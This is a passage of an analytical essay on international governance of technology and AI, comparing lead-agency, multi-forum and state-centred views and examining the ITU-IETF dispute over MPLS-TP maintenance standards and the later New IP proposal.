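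The society wants the same restraint now. Before the Doha conference in November 2026, it supported ITU studies of AI only if they stayed within the agency's technical remit and were coordinated with work elsewhere. It also opposed making cybersecurity a priority theme in the ITU's strategic plan. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) similarly backs the ITU's role in AI within its mandate and asks the agency to avoid duplicating other bodies' work. It also calls for no nominal growth in the unit that determines member states' contributions, which would make it harder for the agency to expand.

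It is hard to know how much of the Internet's success came from keeping the ITU out, because there was no second Internet under ITU control to compare it with, and American public funding and cheap computers also mattered. Governments still needed the ITU for other things, such as the international framework for allocating radio spectrum.

The Internet is also an odd example of the benefits of competition. Nye found that its domain names and technical standards had a relatively coherent and hierarchical regime, with high compliance, while areas such as espionage had few shared rules. The Internet Society wants each job left with the body that already does it, rather than having the ITU try out rival protocols and let users decide. That is an argument for a division of labour, and someone who thinks AI governance needs more experiments could reasonably want the ITU to run some.

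Many developing countries have a different objection, that multistakeholder bodies give them little say. Nye reports that they expected to do better in the ITU, where states bargain in blocs as they do elsewhere in the UN. They also disliked that ICANN, which coordinates domain names, was a US non-profit and at the time partly accountable to the US Commerce Department. Americans were also over-represented in the IETF, which Nye attributes to their technical expertise and the Internet's American origins.

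The developing countries have a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't show that the ITU would write better standards. A government's vote may also serve its censors or its state telephone company more than its citizens. Still, keeping the ITU's mandate narrow doesn't give these countries more influence elsewhere. Nye thought programmes to develop these countries' technical capabilities could sway some of them. The same may be true of AI, given how highly governments ranked capacity-building in the run-up to the UN's Global Dialogue.

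### When a small agreement isn't enough

A small agreement on climate change does some good even if most countries stay out, because every tonne of emissions avoided helps a little. Keohane and Victor contrast this with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. One country might be able to do that alone, so the problem is stopping countries from acting too readily. The most dangerous AI systems are more like geoengineering. If ten countries restrain their developers and an eleventh lets a company release a model that helps people build biological weapons, all eleven are exposed.

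Limiting an activity in one place can also push it elsewhere. Ostrom calls this leakage, and notes that European limits on emissions may have moved some production to countries with weaker rules. An AI developer might likewise train its next model wherever the rules are loosest.

A small group could still be enough if it included everyone able to build the dangerous systems. For now, the United States and China have so much of the computing power that an agreement between them might cover most of the risk from frontier models. A club of like-minded democracies would not cover most of that risk, because it would leave out China. The group would have to grow as more countries and companies become able to build such systems.

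Members might also be able to put pressure on outsiders. After the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships took effect, ships that broke its rules risked exclusion from major ports, and compliance rose sharply. Countries that control advanced chips or large markets could try something similar with AI. Nye credits treaties, inspections and restraint by suppliers with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine states had them when he wrote, compared with the 25 that people in the 1960s had expected. Slowing the spread of dangerous AI in the same way would buy time, but limiting it to nine countries might not be enough if one uncontrolled system could cause a global disaster.

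*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is more pessimistic about this approach. It argues that overlapping institutions can govern commercial AI, but that strategic AI development belongs to opposed security blocs with incompatible aims. This probably goes too far. As Nye points out about cyberspace, countries can cooperate on crime even while they disagree about espionage, and neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from losing control of its own systems. An agreement limited to that danger might be possible in any of several forums, but only if both governments wanted one.

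## The view that states, not agencies, cause the splits

Some political scientists think quarrels between agencies are mostly conflicts between the governments behind them. If they are right, merging two agencies or redrawing their mandates would change little, because the governments would still disagree. The number of forums may not matter much either, if an agreement depends on whether two governments want it.

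The best-known version of this argument comes from the ITU's own field. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner (1991) compared broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing other countries' territory from above). He argued that many possible agreements would leave everyone better off, but each favoured different countries. In his account, governments fought over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which no side can gain more without another losing, and their relative power decided the result. Most theorists of the time instead thought that governments failed to cooperate because they lacked information or couldn't monitor each other, and that well-designed international institutions would fix this.

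### A game of two standards

A game with made-up numbers shows how this works. Two blocs of countries, A and B, each have their own technical standard. If both use A's standard, A gains 7 and B gains 3. If both use B's, A gains 3 and B gains 7. If they use different standards, their equipment doesn't connect and each gains only 1.

Both sides do better with either common standard than with none, so neither would abandon one once it was in place. But the payoffs don't determine which standard wins. If A commits first, perhaps by installing so much equipment that it can't easily switch, B gets 3 by adopting A's standard and 1 by refusing.

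Now suppose B finds enough allies to set up a rival body that uses B's standard, which would give B 4. B will no longer accept A's standard, which is worth only 3 to it. If these are the only two standards available, A has to choose between B's standard, which gives A 3, and isolation, which gives it 1. A gives way and B gets 7. B never has to set up the rival body, as long as A believes that it would. If A thinks B is bluffing and refuses to give way, B leaves, and A gets 1 instead of 3 while B gets 4 instead of 7.

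Agreement is harder when both sides have alternatives to it. If each can get 4 without the other, neither will accept the other's standard, but a compromise could still work, such as a mixed standard worth 5 to each, or A's standard with a payment of 2 from A to B. If each can get 6 without the other, no compromise will work, because a common standard produces only 10 in total and they can get 12 separately.

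| What A and B can get without each other | Result | Gains to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | A common standard; the side that commits first gets its own | 7 and 3, or 3 and 7 |
| 1 and 4 | B's standard | 3 and 7 |
| 1 and 4, but A thinks B is bluffing | Split | 1 and 4 |
| 4 and 4 | Split, unless they find a compromise | 4 and 4, or 5 and 5 |
| 6 and 6 | Split, and no compromise can prevent it | 6 and 6 |

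Better-organised agencies could help in some of these situations, but not the one in the last row. A shared secretariat, for example, might convince A that B isn't bluffing, or find the compromise worth 5 to each. Agencies can also matter without pursuing their own interests, since a rival body that already has staff and a meeting schedule makes it easier for B to leave. Without that body, B's gain might return to 1.

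The game includes only the two blocs' own gains. If the standard is a safety rule for AI, a split could benefit both blocs and still harm everyone else.

This view also assumes that each side knows what the other could get elsewhere. Governments have to guess, and delaying agreement is one way to find out. In *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, David and Monroe (1994) studied the long delays in standards work in this way, asking whether this kind of game is really about hidden information. Some stalling may therefore be ordinary bargaining, which would happen inside a single body too.

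Krasner's cases fit the game fairly well. Before the 1970s, governments negotiating over the radio spectrum mostly wanted to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone, and they had little trouble agreeing. The same was true of telecommunications before the 1980s. Then new technologies changed which countries had power and what they wanted, and both fields became more contentious. In broadcasting and remote sensing, governments disagreed about basic principles and some were much stronger than others. No set of rules emerged, and the stronger states did what they liked.

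Institutions can still be useful on this view. Krasner accepted that everyone would have been worse off without the rules on spectrum and telecommunications. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, points out that Krasner disagreed with theorists of institutions about emphasis, not logic. Keohane suggests that "distributionally sensitive institutionalism" would be as good a label for Krasner's argument as realism, the school that puts state power first.

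### Does power explain Internet governance?

Drezner made a similar case about the Internet in *The Global Governance of the Internet: Bringing the State Back In* (2004). He opens the article by complaining that globalisation had produced a lot of bad theory. Cato Unbound's *How Global Should Government Be* summarises his broader position, which is that agreement among the great powers on a regulatory standard may be enough to bring the rest of the world along. Global coordination tends not to happen when adjusting would be too great a burden for powerful states.

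The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007) replied that governments' dominance is a historical fact that can change. One of Drezner's two great powers, the European Union, isn't a state, and ICANN was a deliberate departure from government by nations or by treaties between them. But ICANN is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it had ties to the US Commerce Department at the time, and a powerful state can choose to govern through a private body.

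A better objection comes from research on private standards organisations. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) presents Büthe and Mattli's argument that a country's influence in these organisations depends on how well companies and other interested groups are organised at home, and on how well its national standards bodies fit with the international ones, rather than on its economic power. If so, a mid-sized economy with good national committees can have more influence than a larger one. This counts against explaining everything by state power, but it doesn't make agencies the cause of the conflict, because the competing interests are still national.

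### When dissatisfied states change forums

*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how governments respond when they can't get what they want from an existing international body. In contested multilateralism, a dissatisfied coalition turns to another body whose rules or practices conflict with or significantly modify those of the established one. Moving to a body that already exists is called regime shifting, and founding a new one is called competitive regime creation. Overlap between bodies doesn't meet the definition on its own, so China's sponsorship of WAICO would count only if WAICO's rules or practices came to conflict with those of other bodies.

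Morse and Keohane's account of how a coalition gets to this point closely resembles the game. The established body carries on as before unless the coalition has an outside option. If the coalition can credibly threaten to use one, the established body will normally adapt to keep its authority. A split becomes possible when other members don't believe the threat, or when someone with a veto blocks the change. Morse and Keohane include an organisation's own bureaucracy among the possible blockers, so their theory allows for agencies to cause some splits.

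One account of how rich countries moved patent rules from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) to the Uruguay Round of trade talks is good evidence for the state-centred view. Developing countries wanted lower minimum standards for themselves, and each country had one vote in WIPO, so the rich countries couldn't win there. Rich countries had more leverage in the trade talks because developing countries feared being shut out of the new trade system. Developing countries had expected the talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods, but by the end they had to accept broad patent rules or lose the benefits of tariff cuts.

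WIPO's staff could probably have done little about this. Afterwards, WIPO's member states told the agency to help countries comply with its rival's rules. WIPO partly recovered its position only when trade negotiations stalled and rich countries no longer had a good alternative. However, the final agreement was almost identical to a draft from the trade body's secretariat, which complicates the story.

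### How far secretariats act for themselves

Many scholars reject the idea that agencies just do what governments tell them. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, found no detailed study of an international organisation that supported it. They argue that secretariats gain independence because people tend to see officials who follow impersonal rules as legitimate, and because officials often know more about the subject than the governments they serve. The World Bank, for example, had far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest. The UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee strongly affects who gets treated as one. An agency whose definition of an "AI incident" was widely adopted could have similar influence.

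Barnett and Finnemore also warn against assuming that officials always want more turf, since professional norms can matter as much as budgets. Many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) opposed the expansion of their own organisations.

Institutions can act against powerful states, as the European Court of Justice did in 2008. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council expanded a list of people whose assets every country had to freeze. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi national on the list, sued in the European courts. The Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied the sanctions, although France and the United Kingdom had endorsed the policy as permanent members of the Council. The Council then appointed an ombudsperson to review cases. Until 2011, its sanctions committee could remove a name only by consensus.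 From then on, the committee needed a consensus to keep a name that the ombudsperson had recommended removing. By 2013, 26 people had come off the list through the ombudsperson, and only three had tried and failed.

Morse and Keohane call this institution-led regime shifting. But governments set up courts to be independent, and few AI bodies have similar independence. Sweden and Denmark had also pressed the Council for changes before the ruling. The case shows that an institution can force powerful states to change course, but it isn't strong evidence that an ordinary secretariat could.

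Secretariats more often act alone by moving into new subjects. Littoz-Monnet's *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics* examines how officials at UNESCO and the World Health Organization used outside experts to expand into the ethics of medicine and biology. UNESCO had no relevant expertise when it started, and the subject was closer to other organisations' mandates. Even the French government's interest seems to have followed a suggestion from UNESCO officials. A researcher who studied only minutes and votes could easily have credited that initiative to France.

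*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026), the largest test so far, used 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations to measure what their staff work on. It compared organisations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, with bodies far removed from AI, such as an African animal-health bureau, as a control group. In organisations whose largest member economy had begun to prioritise international work on AI, the share of work in new jobs devoted to telecommunications and AI rose by about 24 percentage points relative to the control group. Other organisations showed no clear increase.

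The initiative still seems to have come from the staff. In a separate test, Liu found that money governments earmarked for climate didn't predict more climate jobs the following year. Senior officials said they tried to anticipate what their most important member would care about. One former IMF official said the management "tries to be the head of the turf". US officials complained repeatedly that the IMF was straying from its mandate.

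Liu's findings don't cover the ITU. The study combined AI with telecommunications because there were still few AI jobs, and it excluded organisations that already specialised in either. Liu also classified the United States and China as not prioritising global AI governance, even though both had mentioned AI in their UN speeches. This judgement call affects which organisations count as having an interested lead state. Governments can also steer an agency through private conversations that don't show up in funding data.

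Liu's account, in which officials start new work without orders but pick subjects that a powerful member values, is probably closer to the truth than either extreme. If so, agencies can create overlap that no government asked for, and a powerful government could reduce it by losing interest. Within a year of Donald Trump's 2016 election win, the climate share of new work at US-led development organisations fell by about 26 percentage points relative to organisations led by other states.

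A secretariat's influence also depends on the type of decision. Ege and colleagues (2022) found that every secretariat they studied could influence policy, but only in favourable conditions. Their own will mattered when a decision wasn't both complex and contested. Binding limits on AI training would be both, so secretariats probably have less influence over them than over training programmes or voluntary guidance. Formal powers are also an imperfect guide to influence. According to *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (2024), some secretariats with little formal autonomy, including the OSCE's, make up for it by being entrepreneurial.

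### Where the three views part

Supporters of a lead body, supporters of several bodies and those who blame states disagree about whether agencies or states cause the splits, whether overlap does more harm than it prevents, and whether an agreed division of labour can last without a shared interest.

The best evidence on who causes the splits would come from cases in which agency staff and governments wanted different things. The agencies would seem responsible if two secretariats kept fighting over a subject after their main members had agreed on it, or if one started a programme before any government had asked for it. The states would seem responsible if the same governments opposed each other in every forum and the agencies settled their disputes as soon as those governments did. Formal resolutions are weak evidence either way, since agency staff may have suggested them.

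To show that overlap does harm, critics need a specific decision that came late or not at all because experts were busy elsewhere or governments were waiting for a better offer from another body. They also need some reason to think that a single body would have done better, since single bodies can be slow too. Defenders of overlap need a case in which one forum failed and another completed the work. That second forum must not depend on the same governments' consent, because the calculation for three forums assumes that their chances of success are independent.

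It is hardest to judge whether a division of labour holds, because most agreements between agencies look stable until something tests them. The useful cases are those in which a new technology or a shift in power gave one side more to gain by breaking the agreement. Someone who thinks states cause the splits would expect the agreement to collapse at that point. If it survived because a higher body enforced it, that would support having a lead body. If it survived without an enforcer because the two organisations had come to rely on each other's work, that would be more reason to think several bodies can sort out their roles themselves.

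## Can two standards bodies share one technology? The ITU and the IETF

Standards bodies and Internet engineers first competed without an agreed division of labour. In the late 1970s, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began designing a complete set of rules for connecting computers, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The CCITT, the ITU committee that later became ITU-T, also worked on OSI. Meanwhile, a smaller group of researchers, mostly with US military funding, was building TCP/IP, the protocols that the Internet still uses. For much of the 1980s, many governments expected OSI to win, and from 1990 the US government told its agencies to ask for it when they bought new networks.

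Users settled the contest by adopting TCP/IP. The US research network ARPANET switched to it in January 1983, and universities could get it cheaply with a popular version of the Unix operating system. The OSI committees had to satisfy many governments and companies, so their standards came out slowly, and the first products were often expensive and incomplete. By the mid-1990s most buyers had stopped waiting, and the US government had dropped its OSI requirement.

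Committees spent well over a decade on the losing effort, OSI, and manufacturers wrote OSI software that few customers used. Some of the work survived. The digital certificates that secure websites come from the CCITT's work on directories. Many large networks still use IS-IS, an OSI protocol for finding paths within a network, while others use the Internet's own OSPF. Sprecher and Hong (2012), in *The Reasons for Selecting a Single Solution for MPLS Transport Profile*, count this as a continuing cost, because router makers have to build and maintain both. Operators can tolerate the split because a third protocol connects their networks to each other, whichever of the two they use inside.

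Sprecher and Hong were writing for the IETF about a later dispute, over MPLS. OSI and TCP/IP were separate systems, so buyers could choose one and ignore the other. But MPLS was a single technology that the ITU and the IETF both wanted to develop.

### MPLS and its maintenance tools

MPLS (multiprotocol label switching) is an IETF technology for steering traffic through large networks. The first router attaches a short label to each packet of data. Each later router reads the label, looks up where to send the packet next, and swaps the label for one the next router recognises. The packets therefore follow a set path, which the operator can change if a link breaks.

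Telephone companies became interested in MPLS for their transport networks, the long-distance systems that carry phone calls, Internet traffic and other data. These networks traditionally used fixed circuits, which tie up capacity even when nobody is sending anything. Packets can share capacity, so they are cheaper. But the companies didn't want to lose the operations, administration and maintenance (OAM) tools that came with the circuits.

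OAM tools send small test messages along the same path as customers' data. If the messages stop arriving, the equipment raises an alarm and can switch to a backup path. Other messages measure delay and lost packets, or help technicians find the failed section. *Working with ITU-T* (Andersson and Bryant, 2008) adds that operators wanted to set up paths from a central management system and to keep traffic flowing if the control software crashed.

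### T-MPLS and the 2008 agreement

ITU-T started work on its own version of MPLS, called Transport MPLS or T-MPLS, in 2006, according to *Internet interoperability in doubt as ITU & IETF split over MPLS standards* by Ntoko (2011), who was the ITU's head of corporate strategy. The designers borrowed the IETF's label format but didn't discuss it much with the IETF until late. By then they had reused several parts of the format in ways that clashed with existing equipment. *Uncoordinated Protocol Development Considered Harmful* (Bryant and Morrow, 2009), written for the board that oversees the Internet's architecture, describes four conflicts.

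| Part of the packet | What IETF-standard routers expect | What the T-MPLS designers did | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 14 | A maintenance message in a format that ITU-T set in 2002 | Relied on later versions of the format, and had every router on the path check for the label | Older equipment doesn't recognise newer messages, and hardware built to the two designs is incompatible |
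| Labels 16 to 31 | Ordinary traffic | Gave them special meanings in an early version | Routers mistake customers' data for maintenance messages |
| "Time to live", a counter | It only ever goes down, so a packet stuck in a loop eventually dies | Considered letting some routers raise it | Packets circle endlessly after a fault |
| Three bits marked "experimental" | The traffic's priority | Took the name literally and used the bits for maintenance levels | Equipment confuses the two meanings |

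The people who first proposed T-MPLS assumed it would always run in separate networks, so these differences wouldn't matter. Engineers call this the "ships in the night" argument. Bryant and Morrow reject it because nobody can guarantee that two networks will never connect, especially when something goes wrong. Operators also buy each other and merge their networks. If both versions use the same identifying number, a router can't distinguish between them.

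The IETF had made a similar mistake. In 1994 it published a method for sending Internet traffic over telephone companies' optical networks, and wrongly stated that a step called scrambling was unnecessary. Without scrambling, networks lost or misread data. The IETF fixed the method with help from ITU-T and American experts. In both cases, engineers had misunderstood a technology that the other group knew well, which is enough to explain the mistakes without any rivalry.

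The IETF's leaders gave ITU-T two options. It could bring its requirements to the IETF and let the IETF extend MPLS to meet them, or it could build a completely separate technology with a new name and its own identifying numbers. After a meeting in Stuttgart in September 2007, the two bodies set up a Joint Working Team, which reported in April 2008. Bryant and Andersson (2009), in *Joint Working Team (JWT) Report on MPLS Architectural Considerations*, set out what it recommended:

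- The IETF would extend MPLS for transport networks through its own standards process. The result would be called MPLS-TP.
- ITU-T would stop work on T-MPLS, explain how to fit MPLS-TP into transport networks, and refer to the IETF's documents for the protocols themselves.

The team found that one set of OAM tools could do everything required. It didn't explore separate technologies, because the IETF preferred the first option and it looked feasible.

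Malcolm Johnson, the director of the ITU's standards bureau, praised the "great spirit of cooperation" between the two bodies, and the IETF's chair, Russ Housley, called the agreement a significant milestone. ITU-T adopted the report that December.

But the agreement settled only who would design the OAM tools. It left open which tools they would design and what would happen if operators disliked them. Some people saw the problem early. In a June 2009 email to the IETF's discussion list, Petch (2009) wrote that the differences had "just been moved to another forum". Petch judged cooperation by whether the two bodies could produce standards that both accepted, and they were a long way from that.

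### The vote of February 2011

One candidate for the OAM tools extended those that MPLS networks already used. The other adapted tools from Ethernet, which worked more like those in the old circuit networks. The IETF's working group chose the first, partly because the joint team had recommended reusing existing MPLS tools where possible.

Some large operators pushed for a second standard. ACG Research (2011), a consultancy hostile to their position, said China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom and Telecom Italia were already deploying OAM tools from the abandoned T-MPLS. It believed they wanted a second standard because they had installed this equipment.

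The responsible ITU-T group, Study Group 15, met in Geneva in February 2011, with 345 delegates from 26 countries. After several attempts at compromise failed, the governments voted, which is so rare that the ITU's *Meeting Executive Summary* (2011) calls the vote "historic". They gave first-stage approval to the Ethernet-based method as Recommendation G.8113.1, but made final approval depend on the IETF assigning it an identifying number. A second Recommendation, G.8113.2, would cover the IETF's tools once the IETF had finished them.

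The ITU's main justification was the IETF's delay. The ITU (2011) complained in a press release that the IETF had promised its technical input by mid-2009 and hadn't delivered it, while operators were already using more than 100,000 MPLS-TP nodes (pieces of network equipment). The ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, argued that working with other organisations shouldn't stop the ITU from serving its own members.

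The press release also accused the IETF of "unilaterally" disbanding its design team in October 2009. This looks unfair. The ITU's *Ad Hoc group on MPLS-TP*, a web page for the ITU side of the joint work, explains that the team had "fulfilled its purpose" and that regular IETF working groups had taken over its drafts. But the work did run late. The IETF announced the publication of the core specifications in December 2011, about two and a half years later than the ITU had expected. Sprecher and Hong reply that ITU-T's experts took part in this work and shared responsibility for its speed. They also expected a second method to slow the first, since the same people would have to discuss both.

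The IETF and the Internet Society responded on the day of the vote. Their statement, which Chambers (2011) sent to the society's chapters as *Statement relating to today's ITU-T SG15 MPLS development decision*, called the decision a "serious breach" of the 2008 agreement. It predicted that products built to the two standards wouldn't work together and that this would, over time, endanger the globally connected Internet.

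### Did operators need two sets of tools?

Supporters of the second method thought operators' needs were too varied for one set of tools. *MPLS-TP OAM Recommendations* (2011), a Japanese submission to ITU-T, argued that both methods had strong support from operators, that the market couldn't wait, and that standards bodies should encourage open competition. Another Japanese submission, *Possible scenario and actions to allow progress on MPLS-TP* (2011), described two kinds of customer. Some wanted a network that ran like their old circuits and did not need most Internet features. Others wanted compatibility with their existing MPLS equipment, and one-way paths for services such as video distribution.

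Sprecher and Hong answer most of this. They note that a network's familiar look and feel comes from its management software and the functions it offers, which don't depend on the format of the test messages. They call the distinction between two kinds of network circular, because one of the main differences people cited was the choice of OAM tools. An operator who wanted something as close as possible to Ethernet could buy Ethernet, and making MPLS-TP similar to Ethernet wouldn't remove the need for translation where the two met.

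Their main worry was about paths that cross several networks. Operators can't test a whole path unless the equipment at both ends uses the same OAM tools. With two standards, operators could keep their networks apart, install both sets of tools everywhere, or translate between them at the borders. Sprecher and Hong expected installing both sets to more than double the cost. They thought translation would be fragile because each crossing could lose information.

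These are good arguments for choosing one method before anyone has bought equipment, but they are weaker for an operator that already has thousands of machines with the other tools. Sprecher and Hong warn that changing methods would require expensive hardware upgrades in the field and probably interrupt service. An operator that had installed the Ethernet-based tools could use the same point to argue against switching.

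The IETF also hasn't always insisted on a single method. When it standardised ways to carry old telephone circuits over packet networks, attempts at compromise failed, so it published three methods. It made one compulsory in all equipment so that any two products could at least communicate that way. In another case, it let two protocols for setting up MPLS paths develop side by side, then stopped work on one when manufacturers and operators clearly preferred the other.

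Some engineers on the IETF's side also thought the public warnings went too far. Baker (2011), of the network equipment maker Cisco, replied to the statement on an Internet Society mailing list. Baker praised both organisations' engineering and noted that operators normally use OAM tools within a network, not between networks, but objected that manufacturers would now have to offer both sets of tools. Ntoko argued for the ITU that if each set of messages had its own number, they wouldn't interfere with each other, and customers' traffic would be unaffected even where the OAM tools didn't work together.

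### The number only the IETF could assign

Every OAM message in MPLS-TP carries a number, or code point, that the receiving equipment uses to interpret it. The numbers are listed in a public registry, and only the IETF could authorise a new one for this purpose. Without a new number, makers of G.8113.1 equipment would have had to use one meant for experiments, which someone else might be using for something different.

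This gave the IETF considerable leverage. *Email exchange between the Director of TSB and the IETF Chair* (Johnson and Housley, 2011) records the two men's attempt to reach a deal in November 2011. Housley wanted ITU-T either to withdraw G.8113.1 or to change its title and content to make clear that it wasn't part of MPLS-TP. Johnson said a change along those lines was already planned and asked whether the IETF could then assign the number. Housley replied that only the IETF's participants could decide this, by consensus.

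Japan's government then submitted a package deal. ITU-T would approve both Recommendations in December, but both approvals would lapse unless the IETF assigned the number by 10 January 2012. Connections between a network with Ethernet-based tools and one with MPLS tools would use the MPLS tools. This rule was close to the IETF's earlier compromise of a compulsory default with other options.

Housley called the new title a step in the right direction but expected technical changes too. Johnson answered that the revised draft no longer used the term "MPLS-TP OAM" and asked what else was wrong. Housley posted most of the exchange to the IETF's public mailing list in *Recent note to ITU-T Director regarding MPLS-TP and G.8113.1* (2011).

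A quick deal was very difficult because the two bodies make decisions differently. Governments at the ITU could vote for a package with a deadline, but the IETF's chair couldn't promise anything on behalf of the people on its mailing lists, and told Johnson that "no one can predict IETF consensus".

Opponents of G.8113.1 were also lobbying governments. In August 2011 Carpenter (2011) asked New Zealand's network operators to speak up for a single standard, having heard that public opposition from New Zealand would help "certain much larger countries" to vote against G.8113.1. Forty countries attended the December meeting, up from 26 in February, according to the ITU's *Overview of the sixth Study Group 15 meeting* (2011).

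The December meeting approved neither Recommendation. Huub van Helvoort (2011), of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, blamed the failure of G.8113.1 on the missing number. G.8113.2 was based on the IETF's own tools and nobody had objected to it in September, but it also failed, as Johnson (2012) informed the ITU's members in *Non-approval of new Recommendation ITU-T G.8113.2/Y.1372.2*. The study group sent G.8113.1 to ITU-T's four-yearly assembly, due in November 2012, and formally asked the IETF for the number. Mansfield (2012) forwarded the request to the IETF's mailing lists in *New Liaison Statement, "LS370"*.

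By now, ITU-T couldn't agree on G.8113.1 without a number, but the IETF wanted a stable, approved standard before it issued one. On 15 May 2012, the IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved the number but told the registry not to issue it until ITU-T had formally approved G.8113.1 (IESG, *Document Action*, 2012). ITU-T's members could then vote knowing that the number would follow.

The assembly met in Dubai and on 20 November 2012 approved both Recommendations, G.8113.1 (ITU, *Operations, administration and maintenance mechanism for MPLS-TP in packet transport networks*, 2012) and G.8113.2 (ITU, *Operations, administration and maintenance mechanisms for MPLS-TP networks*, 2012). The next day the IETF (2012) announced the document that assigned the number.

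That document, *Allocation of a Generic Associated Channel Type for ITU-T MPLS Transport Profile* (Betts, 2012), restricts the number, 0x8902, to G.8113.1 messages that serve OAM functions on a list the two bodies had already agreed on. In a note, the steering group declines to endorse the ITU-T method and recommends the IETF's tools instead.

The operators got their standard, and the IETF kept control of the registry. G.8113.1 also gives the IETF's documents precedence if they conflict with it. But its title still describes it as a mechanism "for MPLS-TP", wording Housley had wanted to change.

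### Who drove the split

Most of the pressure seems to have come from manufacturers and operators. The Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE were prominent on one side. Betts worked for ZTE, and van Helvoort guided the request for a number through the IETF. On the other side, Sprecher worked for Nokia Siemens Networks, and Hong, Bryant and Morrow worked for Cisco.

In November 2011 Cisco, Ericsson, Juniper, Nokia Siemens and the US operator Verizon also submitted a joint paper, *Proposal and Comments on MPLS-TP* (2011), to ITU-T. Four days later, Huawei and ZTE submitted *Consideration on the use of a new Ethertype for MPLS-TP* (2011). An Ethertype is a different kind of identifying number, assigned by another standards body, the IEEE. A new one might have let supporters of the Ethernet-based method bypass the IETF's registry. The result would have been much like the separate technology that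 the IETF had offered as an option before 2008.

Governments had the votes, but some were probably acting for their companies. The contacts on Japan's two submissions were engineers at NTT, Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu. This partly supports the view that states cause the splits, since national interests lay behind governments' positions. But those interests were commercial and didn't always divide by country. Telecom Italia was reportedly on the same side as the Chinese operators.

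Officials escalated the dispute, but there is little sign that they started it. In a press release, the ITU blamed the IETF for the delay. The same day, the Internet Society's *Internet Engineering Task Force and ITU Diverge on Internet Standard* (2011) repeated the warnings about the Internet's future for a less technical audience. In the discussion that Baker had joined, De Larrinaga (2011) worried that people could read the society's message as a "territorial spat". By that autumn, Johnson was working harder to find a compromise than to defend the vote.

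People on the two sides also worked together. Betts had co-chaired the joint group and helped write the IETF's requirements for MPLS-TP. Sprecher and Hong wrote a document arguing against the method that Betts and van Helvoort had supported, and thanked both of them for their help with it.

Much of the dispute would have disappeared if the IETF had adopted the Ethernet-based tools, because the operators would have had little reason to go to ITU-T. So the disagreement was mainly about technology, but partly about turf. Housley objected that G.8113.1 hadn't come from the IETF's process, and that objection would have applied however good the method was. Bryant and Morrow defend requiring that process by arguing that a number can safely have only one meaning, so one body must have the final say over it. That is a strong argument for a single registry but a weaker one against letting another body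 write a protocol that has its own number.

The case also fits the game of two standards fairly well. One side had already installed a lot of equipment, so it could do without the common standard, and threats of lost interoperability had little effect on it.

### Did the predicted harm come?

The narrowest prediction came true because a product with only one set of tools can't run OAM tests with a product that has only the other. The broadest one appears to have been wrong, since more than a decade later there is no sign that MPLS maintenance tools have broken the Internet into incompatible parts. The ITU's 2024 *MPLS-TP OAM and equipment specifications* presents the two Recommendations side by side, each with its own equipment standard.

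Manufacturers that sold to both groups of customers presumably paid more, as Baker and Sprecher and Hong expected. It's hard to say how much, because companies don't usually publish the cost of supporting one extra feature. Products using the Ethernet-based method did work with each other. The steering group's May 2012 notice mentions reports that four manufacturers had implemented G.8113.1 and successfully tested their equipment together.

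The evidence of delay is better. In 2008, the two bodies expected ITU-T to approve Recommendations on the OAM tools in 2009. It approved them in late 2012. Some of the delay came from an ordinary disagreement between operators, which a single body would also have had to resolve. But G.8113.1 took 21 months to get from first-stage to final approval, largely because of the dispute over the number, which wouldn't have arisen in the same way if one body had controlled both the standard and the registry. G.8113.2 failed to win approval in December 2011 and waited another 11 months, even though the disagreement was mostly about G.8113.1.

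The conflict also took up experts' time. Bryant and Morrow, looking back at the T-MPLS phase, write that resolving it "consumed the very resources" that the engineers needed to design a good architecture. Operators that had installed T-MPLS would also have to make a risky and complicated change to MPLS-TP.

Operators kept buying equipment while they waited for an approved standard. The ITU counted over 100,000 MPLS-TP nodes in February 2011. By May 2012, the IETF had received reports of more than 350,000 nodes that had the functions in G.8113.1 or would get them in an upgrade, though the two counts aren't directly comparable. A similar delay to a safety standard could be especially harmful, because companies would go on deploying the technology while the two bodies argued about the rules for it.

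### New IP

The next big dispute began in September 2019, when Huawei, backed by Chinese operators and China's industry ministry, asked ITU-T to start work on a new network architecture called New IP. They argued that existing Internet protocols couldn't guarantee the delivery times that holographic calls and remote surgery would need. They also wanted more flexible addressing so that very different kinds of networks could connect.

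The IETF replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that the Internet needed a wholesale replacement. It said its own groups were already extending existing protocols for several of these uses. Some Western governments and civil society groups also objected, partly because they feared the new design would give states more control over what people do online. ITU-T never adopted New IP as a programme of work, although some of the ideas later returned under other names.

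New IP had some of the same supporters as G.8113.1, but it failed. One likely reason is that no operator had already filled its network with New IP equipment, so its supporters had little to fall back on when others refused. The IETF could also sustain its opposition more easily because New IP concerned the Internet's central protocol rather than a maintenance tool that most users never see. Relations between China and the United States had also worsened by then, so it is hard to know how much each factor mattered.

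### What written agreements can do

Throughout the MPLS dispute, the two bodies had formal procedures for cooperation, which they had first agreed on in 1998 and revised in 2002. T-MPLS still went wrong four years after that revision because the designers didn't realise how much they needed to check. The current version of the procedures, an IETF document numbered RFC 6756, dates from September 2012, two months before the settlement over G.8113.1. One of its editors was Stephen Trowbridge, who had chaired the part of Study Group 15 that dealt with MPLS-TP. RFC 6756 explains how each body can follow the other's work, send it formal messages and share drafts. It is guidance and doesn't give anyone the power to settle a dispute.

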